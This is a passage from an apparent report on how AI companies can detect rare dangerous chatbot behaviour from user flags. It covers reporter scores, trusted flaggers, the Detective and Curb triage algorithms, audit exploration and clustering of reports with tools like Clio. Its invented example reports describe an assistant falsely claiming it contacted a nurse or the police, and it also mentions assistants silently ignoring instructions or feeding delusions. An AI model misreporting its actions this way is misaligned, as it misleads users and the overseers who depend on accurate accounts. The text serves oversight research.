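Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, since it depends on how many dangerous chats the reporter saw but didn't flag. Two people may each have 20 upheld flags out of 25, but if one saw 25 dangerous chats and the other saw 1,000, their sensitivities are 80% and 2%. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the chats they didn't flag. On a public site, what people see also depends on whom they follow. Kayes and colleagues found that the follower network on Yahoo Answers influenced which users people monitored for abuse.

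### Spam and phishing

The most detailed test of reporter scores comes from email. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a system that groups near-identical messages, adds up the trust scores of trusted users who reported each group as spam, and blocks the group once the total passes a threshold.

A new user starts with a trust of 0. In the main test, the first person to report a new spam message gained 30% of the distance between their current trust and 1. Anyone who marked a message as legitimate after the trusted users had identified it as spam lost half of their trust. Three rewards would raise a new user's trust to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66, and one bad report would then halve it to 0.33. This score responds quickly to changes in a user's behaviour, but unlike a Beta distribution, it doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

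Zheleva and colleagues ran the system on 30 days of past complaints to a large email provider, which received about 1.5 million spam reports a day. On 20 different days, they selected people with clean, prompt records as trusted users, let the system update the membership, and measured the results over the following ten days. The combined group had 34,803 members, less than 1% of the provider's accounts. Of the user-reported spam groups that had got past the existing filter, 43.8% were reported by at least one trusted user. This share dropped considerably when the system required more than one trusted report. For more than a third of the spam groups, trusted users' average report came at least a day before other people's, and they were slower for only 6%.

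Most of the benefit came from initially choosing people with good records. The starting groups covered 40.8% without any updating of trust. Zheleva and colleagues couldn't measure how often trusted users reported legitimate messages as spam, because nobody had labelled the legitimate messages. This is a large gap in the evidence, since people who reported everything would have had perfect coverage.

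PhishTank, a public database of phishing sites (fake websites that steal passwords and bank details), lets anyone submit an address and has users vote on whether it is genuine phishing. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, studied about 200,000 submissions from 2007 and found that frequent contributors were much more accurate:

| Addresses submitted by the user | Share that voters rejected |
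|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 to 10 | 30% |
| 11 to 100 | 17% |
| Most active users | 1.2% |

Submitters with long records were right more often, perhaps because people learn with practice or because less accurate submitters stop sooner. Even so, one-time submitters were right more than half the time.

A reporter can also have a good record without any skill. About 97% of submissions to PhishTank were real phishing, so a user who voted "phish" every time without looking would be right about 97% of the time. That makes it easy to build a reputation in order to abuse it later. A company could spot such users by estimating sensitivity and the false-flag rate separately. Both would be 100% for a user who always votes "phish", which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

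Moore and Clayton also calculated that excluding everyone with more than 5% of their submissions rejected would remove 44% of submitters and 8,433 valid reports, or 5% of the phishing addresses. PhishTank could perhaps tolerate that loss because other people kept reporting the same criminals' sites, but a private chat with an AI has only one person who can report it.

### Does reporting skill last?

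Some reporters will look skilled by luck. Say 100,000 people each send five flags, and every flag has the same 20% chance of being right. About 670 people will get four or five right. If the company puts them on a trusted list, still only 20% of their flags will be right the next month. A reputation system is therefore useful only if reporters' accuracy in one period predicts their accuracy in the next.

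*Can You Spot the Fakes?* (Freeman, 2017) looked for LinkedIn members with lasting skill at flagging fake accounts and found few. This is a serious problem for any plan to recruit a large group of trusted users from ordinary ones.

Evidence from Facebook is more encouraging, but it concerns friend requests rather than flags. According to *Friend or Faux* (2020), more than a third of users accepted requests from real and fake accounts at rates that differed by a factor of at least 1.5. One acceptance is weak evidence, but ten independent acceptances from people who favour real accounts by that factor would multiply the odds that an account is real by about 58. Facebook also knows which requests each person turned down, whereas flags don't show what a reporter saw and ignored. An AI company could collect similar data by asking a random sample of users a yes-or-no question after a chat, but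 only for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested weighting each report by its sender's accuracy, using five days of activity on a mock social network where software controlled 80 of the 305 accounts. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part. Treating every account with at least one report as a bot gave a precision of 57.5% and a sensitivity of 52.5%. Weighting the reports raised precision to 67.2% and lowered sensitivity to 51.3%.

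The gain in precision is probably overstated, because the researchers estimated each person's accuracy from the same reports they then weighted. Nobody reported 38 of the bots, so no weighting could have found them. Participants never learned whether their reports were right, and they didn't get measurably better over the five days.

### Accredited organisations

A platform can also give priority to a few organisations instead of scoring thousands of individuals. YouTube's Priority Flagger programme did this before the EU's Digital Services Act made "trusted flagger" a legal status. National regulators grant that status for a particular kind of illegal content and can withdraw it if an organisation's reports are inaccurate or poorly supported. Platforms must deal with these organisations' reports before those of ordinary users.

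Point de Contact's 97% removal rate suggests this can work well. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed eight people from seven of the 46 organisations then accredited about the role in practice. They conclude that the status makes platforms act faster and more often but comes with no money. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. At several, everyone who did the flagging also had other duties.

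Platforms' reporting systems added to the organisations' work. One organisation had once sent Meta everything in a single email, but Meta's form accepted only 20 addresses at a time. Another interviewee described a form that took ten addresses and whose link expired after an hour. Some of the organisations' reports also seemed to be missing from the EU's public database of moderation decisions. One interviewee had sent dozens and thought perhaps fewer than ten appeared there. A regulator who judged this organisation by the database would badly underestimate how much it had reported.

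A reporter's success rate also depends on the subject of its reports. An organisation that reported breaches of intellectual property had a very high success rate, and its representative pointed out that such cases are more clear-cut than political content. An equally skilled organisation with a harder subject could easily have a worse record.

Trusted flaggers may use their status only for the subjects they registered, and Sekwenz and colleagues expect causes without a well-resourced organisation to be left out. A new kind of AI harm would start without such an organisation. The sample was small and the researchers didn't interview platforms or regulators, but the scheme's lack of funding is a fact that doesn't depend on participants' impressions.

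An accredited organisation also can't see private chats, so it would depend on users to bring it transcripts. Some trusted flaggers already work this way, and one receives 90% of the reports it handles through an online form. For AI, a suicide-prevention charity could read the transcripts users send it and forward the serious cases to the company. The company would then rely on the charity's track record, even if the user had never reported anything before.

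### When the only witness is new

Track records work best when the same people encounter the same problem repeatedly. At the prevalence in the running example, a user who has five conversations a day would encounter the dangerous behaviour about once in 55 years. An ordinary user's track record must therefore come from more common faults, and skill at noticing those may not extend to the dangerous behaviour.

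Most people may not build up a record. Moore and Clayton's percentages imply that about two thirds of PhishTank's submitters reported only one site, and there is no obvious reason why AI users would report more often. Computer scientists call the lack of information about newcomers the *cold-start problem*. The spam system gave newcomers no influence, which did little harm because many other people received the same email. In a private chat, the user is the only witness, so a company that ignored newcomers would lose every true flag they sent.

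Expertise also varies by subject. A chemist may recognise dangerous instructions for making a nerve agent but be no better than anyone else at noticing that a chatbot is feeding a delusion. Keeping a separate score for each kind of danger leaves even less data for each score. If the reporter with 20 upheld flags out of 25 had spread them evenly over five subjects, each score would be based on 4 upheld flags out of 5, and the estimated precision in each subject would be 20% instead of 47%.

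The company can better estimate a newcomer's reliability by using the records of similar reporters. Suppose experts check 200 flags from first-time reporters who attached a transcript, and uphold 30. The next person in that group could start at 15% instead of 5%. The company should probably group people by what they did, such as attaching a transcript, rather than by who they are. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, the 14 participants without a master's degree scored 0.54 on a scale that combines precision and sensitivity, and the 72 with one scored 0.07. A company that applied this result would trust people with a master's degree less, based on a comparison with only 14 people.

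*SocialFilter* (2009), a design for sharing spam reports between the people who run email servers, gives participants more trust when acquaintances vouch for them. It can also compare two participants' reports about the same sender. Chatbot conversations are private, so reports about them usually can't be compared this way. Vouching favours people with connections, and someone who has spent a month alone with a chatbot that encourages their delusions may have nobody to vouch for them.

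It is often best to score the report itself. A newcomer's flag with a 5% chance of being right has odds of 1 to 19. If it comes with a kind of transcript that is 40 times as common among true reports as among false ones, the odds rise to 40 to 19, a probability of 68%. A veteran's flag starts at 47%, but if it contains only a vague complaint that is ten times as common among false reports, the probability falls to 8%. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the reporter's record and the report's content are separate evidence. They often aren't, because a veteran may have earned a good record by attaching good transcripts, and the company would then count the quality of the transcripts twice.

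### Who loses influence

Reporter scores measure agreement with whoever checks the flags. Suppose a speaker of a minority language submits 20 flags and 10 are right, but the expert reviewers don't understand the context and uphold only 2. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, the estimate of how often this person is right becomes 3/40, or 7.5%. Competent checking would have made it 11/40, or 27.5%. If the company then checks fewer of this person's flags because of the low score, it becomes less likely to discover the mistake.

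A system that measures agreement with other users can be even harsher. In the spam system, people joined the trusted group by reporting the same messages as its members. People who notice a harm that the group misses can't gain trust by reporting it, no matter how often they are right.

Scores can also differ between groups for reasons that have little to do with skill. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, native English speakers scored 0.52 and non-native speakers 0.15, so weighting reports by score would give a typical non-native speaker less than a third of a native speaker's influence. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the topics the bots discussed, such as American health policy, may have contributed to the gap as well as language, so the gap might have been smaller or reversed on other topics.

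Giving every reporter a minimum weight prevents a bad score from silencing anyone completely, but it may not get their reports read. If experts have time for only the 100 highest-ranked flags a day, a flag that the minimum weight raises from 5,000th place to 3,000th still goes unread. Giving every flag a minimum chance of an expert check is therefore more useful. If that minimum were 5%, a group that sent 200 accurate flags a year about the same unrecognised harm could expect experts to read about ten of them.

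Guaranteeing every flag a chance of being checked also rewards anyone who creates thousands of accounts, so the company may need to limit how many checks go to flags from new accounts. The ten checks will achieve little if they go to the same reviewers who misunderstood the earlier flags. At least some should go to people who speak the reporter's language or know the subject. When their verdicts differ from the first reviewers', the company should correct the reporter's score.

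## Which flagged cases should experts check first?

Experts can read only a tiny share of what people post or flag. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when the site had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. AI companies have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated tools pick out worrying accounts and conversations, which trained staff then assess in context. The team that Pulitzer Center described was too small to keep up.

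Suppose the company in the running example can have experts check 200 of its 10,002 flagged conversations a day. A check may find a dangerous chat, and it also shows whether the reporter was right, which should help the company choose later cases. Delay is also a problem, because the model keeps talking to people in the meantime. A *crowd detection system* uses many people's flags to decide which cases experts check, and learns from the results. Researchers designed two such systems, Detective and Curb, to stop fake news on social networks.

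### How Detective chooses

In *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2018) present Detective, an algorithm that chooses which stories to send to experts. They had in mind a tool Facebook had launched in Germany for reporting false stories. In each round, which could be a day, new stories spread and some of the users who see them flag them. Detective then sends a fixed number of stories to experts, and the platform blocks any they judge fake.

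The algorithm describes each user with three numbers. With probability γ, the user abstains, meaning that they scroll past without considering whether the story is true. A user who does consider it flags a fake story with probability β and leaves a genuine one alone with probability α. This gives:

sensitivity = (1 − γ) × β

false-flag rate = (1 − γ) × (1 − α)

Suppose a user considers every story and correctly judges 90% of the fake ones and 90% of the real ones. A flag from them multiplies the odds that a story is fake by 9, and the absence of a flag divides the odds by 9. If the same user considers only one story in ten, their sensitivity drops to 9% and their false-flag rate to 1%. A flag from them still multiplies the odds by 9, but the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.92, so it is very weak evidence that the story is real.

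Detective estimates the probability that a story is fake by starting with the odds for stories in general. For each person who saw the story, it multiplies the odds by that person's ratio for a flag or for silence. This assumes that, among fake stories and among real ones, whether one person flags a story is independent of whether others do. If one story in five is fake, the odds start at 1 to 4. Flags from two of the 90% users each multiply the odds by 9, giving 81 to 4, or a probability of about 95%.

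A less suspicious story can be worth checking first if many more people would see it. Detective estimates how many more people would see each story, which is the value of stopping it now if it is fake. It multiplies this number by the probability that the story is fake to get the expected value. A story that is 95% likely to be fake and has 100 viewers left has an expected value of 95, while one that is 30% likely to be fake and has 1,000 viewers left has an expected value of 300, so Detective would check the second story first.

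All this depends on the users' error rates, which Detective estimates from the experts' verdicts. It keeps two Beta distributions for each user, one for fake stories and one for genuine ones, and updates them by counting, as with upheld and rejected flags. In each round it draws one random value from every distribution, rather than using the averages, and picks the stories that would be best to check if those values were the users' true error rates. Statisticians call this *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling.

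For example, using the precision scores from the previous section, a newcomer with a Beta(1, 19) distribution and a veteran with 5 upheld flags out of 100 both have an estimated precision of 5%. A random draw from the newcomer's distribution exceeds 10% about 14% of the time, compared with only 2% for the veteran's. The newcomer's flags therefore rank high more often, and experts find out how precise the newcomer's flags are.

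### Why a best guess can lose for ever

*Exploitation* means checking the cases that look best on current evidence, while *exploration* means checking cases to learn. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a system which always relies on a single best estimate of each user's error rates can keep accumulating *regret* at a constant rate forever. Regret is the loss relative to an algorithm that knows everyone's true error rates.

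The proof uses two users. The first is known to be right slightly more than half the time, say 51%. The second is either always right or always wrong, but it is not known which. Suppose half of all stories are fake, each user flags a different story in every round, and experts can check only one story per round.

If the two possibilities are equally likely, the best single estimate is that the second user is right 50% of the time. The system therefore checks the first user's story, which has a 51% chance of being fake. The verdict gives no information about the second user, so the system makes the same choice in the next round. If the second user is in fact always right, the system passes over a story that is definitely fake each time. After 1,000 rounds it has caught about 490 fewer fakes than it could have.

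Posterior sampling doesn't get stuck this way. In each round, it has a 50% chance of drawing the value "always right" for the second user and checking that user's story. A single verdict then shows whether the user is always right or always wrong. On average, only one round passes before this check. If the second user turns out to be always wrong, the system has wasted one check.

Learning is generally slower than this, but Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that Detective's expected regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, this limit is only about ten times as high, so the expected regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof covers a simplified case in which a story loses all its value after one round. The limit also includes a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of users and stories, so the proof doesn't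 guarantee that Detective learns fast enough to be useful.

### Detective's test, and why liars helped

Tschiatschek and colleagues used a simulation to test how fast Detective learns. The friendship graph was real, with 4,039 Facebook users and 88,234 connections, but the stories and flags were artificial. 25 new stories appeared in each of the 100 rounds, about 20% of them fake, and experts could check five per round. A third of the users were right 90% of the time, a third guessed, and a third were "spammers" who were wrong 90% of the time.

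Detective did nearly as well as an imaginary algorithm that was told which stories were fake. Over the rounds, its results converged on those of an algorithm given every user's error rates. Checking stories at random, or checking those with the most future viewers regardless of flags, did clearly worse. Detective still worked well when most users abstained.

In another test, every user was either good or a spammer. A simpler method that treated all users as equally reliable got worse as the share of spammers rose, but Detective stayed effective even when spammers were the majority.

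Once Detective has learned who the spammers are, their votes are exactly as informative as those of the good users. The spammers flag 10% of fake stories and 90% of genuine ones, so a flag from a spammer divides the odds that a story is fake by 9, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 9. Detective can use expert verdicts to identify which of two opposing groups is lying, which a latent-class model can't do from votes alone.

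The result therefore depends on spammers lying consistently. Someone who lies half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their reports provide no evidence. Attackers who change tactics once the system trusts them are an even harder problem. The simulated users also fit Detective's assumptions of fixed error rates and independent mistakes, which real users don't.

Known liars would be of little use in AI chats anyway, because a liar's flag is evidence that a chat is harmless, and nearly every chat is. If a known spammer doesn't flag a chat, the odds of danger are multiplied by 9, but even that would raise the probability in the running example only from 0.001% to 0.009%.

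### Curb and the question of when to check

Waiting for more flags makes a verdict more certain but lets more people see the story. *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (Kim, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) concentrates on this trade-off. Its algorithm, Curb, uses *optimal control*, the mathematics of adjusting an action over time to keep some quantity as low as possible. Curb adjusts how likely a story is to be sent to experts at each moment, to minimise a combination of people's exposure to misinformation and the effort of checking. It treats all users as equally reliable and doesn't learn about individuals.

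The solution is fairly simple:

checking rate = constant × estimated chance of misinformation × rate of new views

The constant is smaller when checks are more expensive. The estimated chance that a story is misinformation rises with the share of its viewers who flagged it. Curb therefore sends a fast-spreading story to experts on weaker evidence than one that hardly anyone is still reading. If many people see a story and few flag it, Curb may never send it to experts.

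Kim and colleagues tested Curb on stories from Twitter (7 fake, 39 genuine) and Weibo (23 fake, 133 genuine). The posts and their timing were real, but the data didn't include who saw or flagged each story. The researchers simulated both, assuming that viewers flagged fake stories 30% of the time and genuine ones 1% of the time. Curb did about as well as a version given each story's true flagging rate, and in most comparisons it beat simpler rules based on the number of flags, the share of viewers who flagged, or the rate of new views. Unlike those rules, it also stopped fake stories before they went viral.

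Curb makes less use of agreement among users than it could, because it averages the evidence from viewers instead of accumulating it as Detective does. With the test's settings, Curb's formula gives a story flagged by 30% of viewers an estimated 33% chance of being misinformation, and a story flagged by 1% a 12% chance. If the first story were fake and the second were genuine but had three times as many new viewers, the genuine one would have a slightly higher checking rate. Detective multiplies the odds, so it would rate a story as almost certainly fake if 30 out of 100 independent viewers had flagged it.

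When the researchers compared how the methods performed over time, they also allowed a generous number of checks, about 15 for the 46 Twitter stories and 64 for the 156 from Weibo, or more than a third of the stories overall.

### The danger of checking only the top of the list

Detective explores because of uncertainty about users. A company may also be wrong about which kinds of case are risky, and insurance and tax investigators have studied the effects of such mistakes.

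Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates one claim at a time and updates its model of fraud after each result. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, it kept picking the same type of claim, and after 1,000 investigations its model had settled on the wrong values. The model converged on the right values when the insurer instead chose claims at random, with riskier claims more likely to be picked.

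Posterior sampling also had trouble in these simulations. It learned early which claims had a high risk of fraud but remained poor at estimating low risks, because it seldom investigated claims that looked safe. The comparison somewhat favoured the random method, because it assumed the correct mathematical form for the relationship between a claim's features and fraud. This weakness of posterior sampling still matters for rare dangers, because most dangerous chats are never flagged and so look safe.

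*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured the cost of exploration using randomly selected audits from 2006 to 2014 by the IRS, the American tax authority. The researchers used these audits to simulate different ways of choosing 600 tax returns a year. The goals were to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax the average person underpays.

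| Method of selection | Tax recovered | Average error in the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Mostly the highest, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Random, weighted towards high amounts | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Adding some random audits cut the error by more than half and reduced the tax recovered by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error. Weighted random selection gave nearly unbiased estimates, but they varied much more. Random audits gave up little revenue here partly because almost half of them found something, whereas in the running example about one random check in 100,000 would find a dangerous conversation.

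The extra checks needn't be purely random. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes several ways to use the exploratory part of a daily budget, including checking transactions whose probability of fraud is near 50%. It also notes that random checks may go to transactions that the system already classifies with confidence. Hardly any flagged AI case has a probability of being dangerous near 50%, so it makes more sense to check cases where the reporter's reliability is uncertain.

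### What changes for AI chats

Detective's simulation had about five fake stories and five checks in each round, so a perfect method of choosing what to check could have caught nearly all the fakes. The company in the running example can check 200 of its 10 million conversations. If its experts picked flagged conversations at random, they would confirm a dangerous one about every 25 days.

Learning about users would also be much slower with private chats, because each expert verdict gives information about only one person. In Detective, a verdict on a news story gives information about everyone who saw it, which may be hundreds of people.

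The largest difference is in what the company can stop. Blocking a fake story protects everyone who hasn't seen it, but a flagged chat has usually already happened, and nobody else was going to read it. The company may still be able to help that user, but to protect others it has to change or withdraw a version of the model or one of its features, such as memory of earlier chats. Experts should therefore record which version and features were in use, because the company may then be able to switch off one feature instead of the whole model.

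The value of a check depends on what the company would do differently as a result. Suppose a check has a 2% chance of revealing an unknown behaviour ten days earlier than the company would otherwise have noticed it, and the behaviour occurs in 100 conversations a day. If the company fixes it promptly, the check prevents 0.02 × 10 × 100, or 20, dangerous conversations on average. A check with a 50% chance of confirming another case of a behaviour that engineers are already fixing prevents almost none, but ranking flags only by their probability of danger would put it first.

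Unlike news platforms, AI companies can run a confirmed case again, but a few harmless answers to the same prompt wouldn't show that the problem had gone. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some queries drew harmful answers only after 10,000 or more attempts. If a prompt draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is still a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts will produce none. The paper uses *importance sampling*, which draws answers from a model that misbehaves more often, then weights each one by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers with far fewer attempts.

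### A plan for 200 checks a day

A reasonable starting split is 120 checks for the flags with the highest expected value, 40 for flags from reporters the company knows little about, and 40 for conversations that nobody flagged. The illustrative yields below assume that a good scoring system puts, on average, one of the day's two true flags in its top 120.

| Cases | Checks a day | What they buy |
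|---|---|---|
| High-scoring flags | 120 | About one confirmed dangerous chat a day |
| Reports from people with little or no track record | 40 | Within ten days, the accuracy of four kinds of reporter to within about 10 percentage points |
| Unflagged chats, chosen at random | 20 | Within a month, a good chance of noticing any problem in more than 1 in 200 chats |
| Unflagged chats that a judge model finds suspicious | 20 | One dangerous chat that users missed about every two months |

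**High-scoring flags.** The score should combine the reporter's record, the content of the report and the number of future conversations the behaviour could affect. Once experts have confirmed several cases of one behaviour, similar flags should move down the list unless checking them could show that the behaviour is spreading or that a fix has failed. The other three groups of checks take the place of the next 80 flags on this list each day. If those 80 would have contained 0.1 true flags on average, the company confirms one fewer case from this list every ten days.

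**Uncertain reporters.** Suppose 800 of the day's flags come from people with little or no track record. Choosing 40 at random gives each report a 5% chance of being checked, however low its score. Almost none of the 40 will concern real danger, so the experts should also record whether each report describes its transcript accurately, since accurate descriptions are common enough to measure. The results mainly improve the starting estimates of how reliable each kind of reporter is, such as first-time users who attach a transcript. If a person or charity sends many reports, the experts should check extra ones early on, because the company can use what it learns to assess the later ones. However, people who describe a chat accurately may not be good at recognising danger, so these accuracy scores should only break ties between otherwise similar reports.

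If experts checked 20 random **unflagged chats** a day, they would find the dangerous behaviour in the running example about once in 14 years. Random checks are useful for finding more common harms that users don't report. For example, about every two months they would find a case of the severe reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations. They also show how often the experts and judge models mistake ordinary chats for dangerous ones.

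The other 20 use the group of 100,000 suspicious unflagged chats described earlier, in which one in 1,250 was dangerous. Pinterest uses a similar method every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that favouring posts with high risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest corrects for this favouring with inverse-propensity weights when it estimates prevalence. Favouring risky posts too strongly makes the estimates less precise, and in one simulation it almost tripled the margin of error. Pinterest's estimates correlate only weakly with the number of user reports that reviewers confirm, a good reason to check unflagged material as well as flags.

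Checking unflagged conversations means reading private exchanges that nobody submitted, so the company would need a legal basis and should remove identifying details first.

A language model could read every chat before the experts do, but it can't replace them. Dangerous behaviour is so rare that even with a low error rate, the model's false positives would far outnumber its true ones, as they do with users' flags.

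Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second model to predict when an AI moderator is wrong, and pass a case to a person if the likely cost of a mistake justifies the cost of a review. They also have the moderator indicate whether it lacks evidence or the rules are unclear. Cases that lack evidence can go to a senior reviewer, while unclear rules may need rewriting.

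In their test, they priced a mistake by the customers it would drive away, and a review cost about two thirds as much. Missing a dangerous chat could cost far more. If it cost as much as 10,000 reviews, it would be worth reading any chat with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. The average flagged chat in the running example has a chance of about 1 in 5,000, so the company should read all 10,002 flagged chats, and a budget of 200 reviews would be much too small.

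The split between urgent and exploratory checks should change when flags surge or reviewers are away. Lykouris and Weng show that fixed thresholds for sending posts to reviewers can work badly because they ignore the length of the queue. Their algorithm sends a post only if the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed outweighs the delay it would cause for others. It also reserves a place in the queue for posts chosen for learning. Reviewers take these first, but only one can wait at a time. An AI company could reserve a place in the same way so that exploratory checks continue when urgent flags surge.

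## How can reports about different conversations be counted together?

To learn about the model's tendency from flagged chats, the company has to notice that a dozen people who never saw each other's chats are describing the same behaviour in different words.

In ordinary software, one good bug report can be enough, because engineers can follow its steps and find the faulty code. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI models need many reports of the same problem, since many of their errors are one-offs and there is no faulty line of code to find. The paper's system, Deblinder, was an early attempt to combine such reports. Paid workers wrote 163 explanations of why a model had misjudged whether someone in a photo was wearing glasses. Deblinder extracted key phrases from the explanations and placed those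 with similar meanings close together on a map. Ten people with machine-learning experience used the map to look for patterns, and seven suspected that thin, clear or missing rims caused errors.

The reports alone couldn't confirm this, because they covered only photos the model had got wrong. It might still have handled most people with clear frames correctly. Deblinder therefore let developers test the model on more photos, or edit a photo (by darkening the frames, for example) and see whether the model's answer changed.

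### From a pile of reports to a cluster

A *cluster* is a group of reports that appear to describe the same kind of behaviour. Language models can now do most of the reading needed to form clusters, but the company should remove duplicates first, so that a chat one user submits three times counts as one event. Merging reports that share a conversation number is safer than deleting similar texts, which would destroy evidence when two users report separate private chats in nearly identical words. The company should also count separate reporters, because twelve chats from one account are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than twelve chats from twelve accounts.

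Next, a language model reads each report with its transcript and writes one sentence about what the assistant did. Without this step, software tends to group reports by topic. Here are three invented reports:

| What the user wrote | Topic | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| "It said a nurse would ring me back. Nobody did." | Health | Falsely claimed to have contacted someone |
| "It told me it had reported my ex to the police." | Harassment | Falsely claimed to have contacted someone |
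| "It gave me the wrong number for the nurse line." | Health | Gave wrong contact details |

The first and third reports share a topic, but the first and second describe the same dangerous behaviour. Searching for particular words wouldn't reliably find such cases. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a test of search systems, includes chats in which the assistant ignored part of an instruction without saying so, and no particular word in the text identifies that failure.

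The language model must also be allowed to answer "nothing notable". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. It can also exaggerate the problem, for example by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

Software then converts each sentence into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. A common way to group the lists is *k-means*, which starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats until little changes. K-means puts every report into a group, even if it fits badly. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead uses a method that finds dense groups and sets outliers aside as noise. A company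 looking for rare dangers should have somebody read those outliers, because the first report of a new danger may not resemble any other report.

A person should also name each cluster and check it by reading some of its reports and some that fell just outside it. This can catch errors like one that Sharma and colleagues found. They were looking for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but in one of the larger groups, users made Claude call them "Master". The classifier had picked up the right words but missed that the roles were swapped.

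Finally, the company adds the model version, the features in use and the date to each report, preferably from its own logs. If nine of twelve reports come from chats with memory switched on, but only a fifth of all chats use memory, engineers can start by investigating memory. The company needs the total number of chats for each version and feature for this comparison, because a widely used version will get more reports of every kind.

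### How broad should a cluster be?

Suppose the assistant in the running example starts falsely claiming to have contacted people. Users flag two of these conversations a day, or 60 a month. One flag in five includes a description, so there are 12 new reports a month. Before the change, four reports a month already seemed to describe this behaviour, mostly because of misunderstandings.

| Clusters used | Usual month | This month |
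|---|---|---|
| "Gave false information" | 900 reports | 912 reports |
| "Falsely claimed to have contacted someone" | 4 reports | 16 reports |
| A separate cluster for each person or office supposedly contacted | 4 clusters of 1 report | 16 clusters of 1 report |

Chance moves a count of 900 up or down by about 30, and a count of 4 by about 2. Twelve more reports would therefore go unnoticed in the larger count but stand out in the smaller one, which would rise to 16. With the narrowest clusters, no cluster would grow, because each of those 16 reports would sit in its own cluster among what may be hundreds of other single reports.

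Real failures easily scatter across many categories. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, had a language model describe what went wrong in 5,001 sessions with coding agents, then clustered the descriptions. They got 538 categories from at most 1,033 failed sessions, an average of fewer than two failed sessions per category. After about 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next one would show a new category of failure had fallen only from about 15% to just under 10%.

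Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already made for earlier failures wouldn't have prevented it. By that test, false claims about nurses and about police probably belong together, and a wrong phone number doesn't belong with them. But engineers often don't know the right fix until they have studied the cluster. Three of Deblinder's ten users had similar trouble deciding how specific to be, and one wavered between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". Another started with a broad idea and narrowed it when tests didn't support it, which seems sensible for chats too.

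### Clio and what followed it

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system for clustering AI chats. It extracts features of each conversation, clusters them with k-means, has a model write a title and summary for each cluster, and arranges the clusters from broad to narrow (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). On 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, it reproduced the correct categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the 10 million daily conversations in the running example would have cost about $4,900 a day at 2024 prices.

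Clio showed that a group of conversations can reveal something that no single one does. It found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated network producing spam, and banned it.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. Starting from reports instead of all chats helps, since 16 similar reports among 3,000 are much easier to find than the 16 chats they describe among 300 million.

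Later work has moved from topics to the assistant's behaviour, which is harder to classify. Sharma and colleagues first screened out irrelevant chats, then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the severity of the rest, and clustered descriptions of the behaviour. The screening kept almost 90% of the relevant chats, and over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. Being within one level is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a judge that always answered "mild" would be more than one level out only on the severe cases.

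In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside teams study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions put chats into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the chats. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. The appendix adds that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgments of the model's behaviour.

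The appendix also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If a company reclustered its reports every week, a cluster could appear to grow only because its boundary had moved. Anthropic recommends using clusters to understand what is happening and fixed categories to measure how often it happens. For the false claims of contact, the company would write a definition after a person had confirmed the cluster, then have a judge model apply it to every old and new report.

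### OpenAI's study of users' reactions

Most users who are unhappy with an answer never press a feedback button, but many show it in their next message. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat and found that about 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, while 82% contained no explicit feedback. Complaints in these messages could therefore supplement formal reports.

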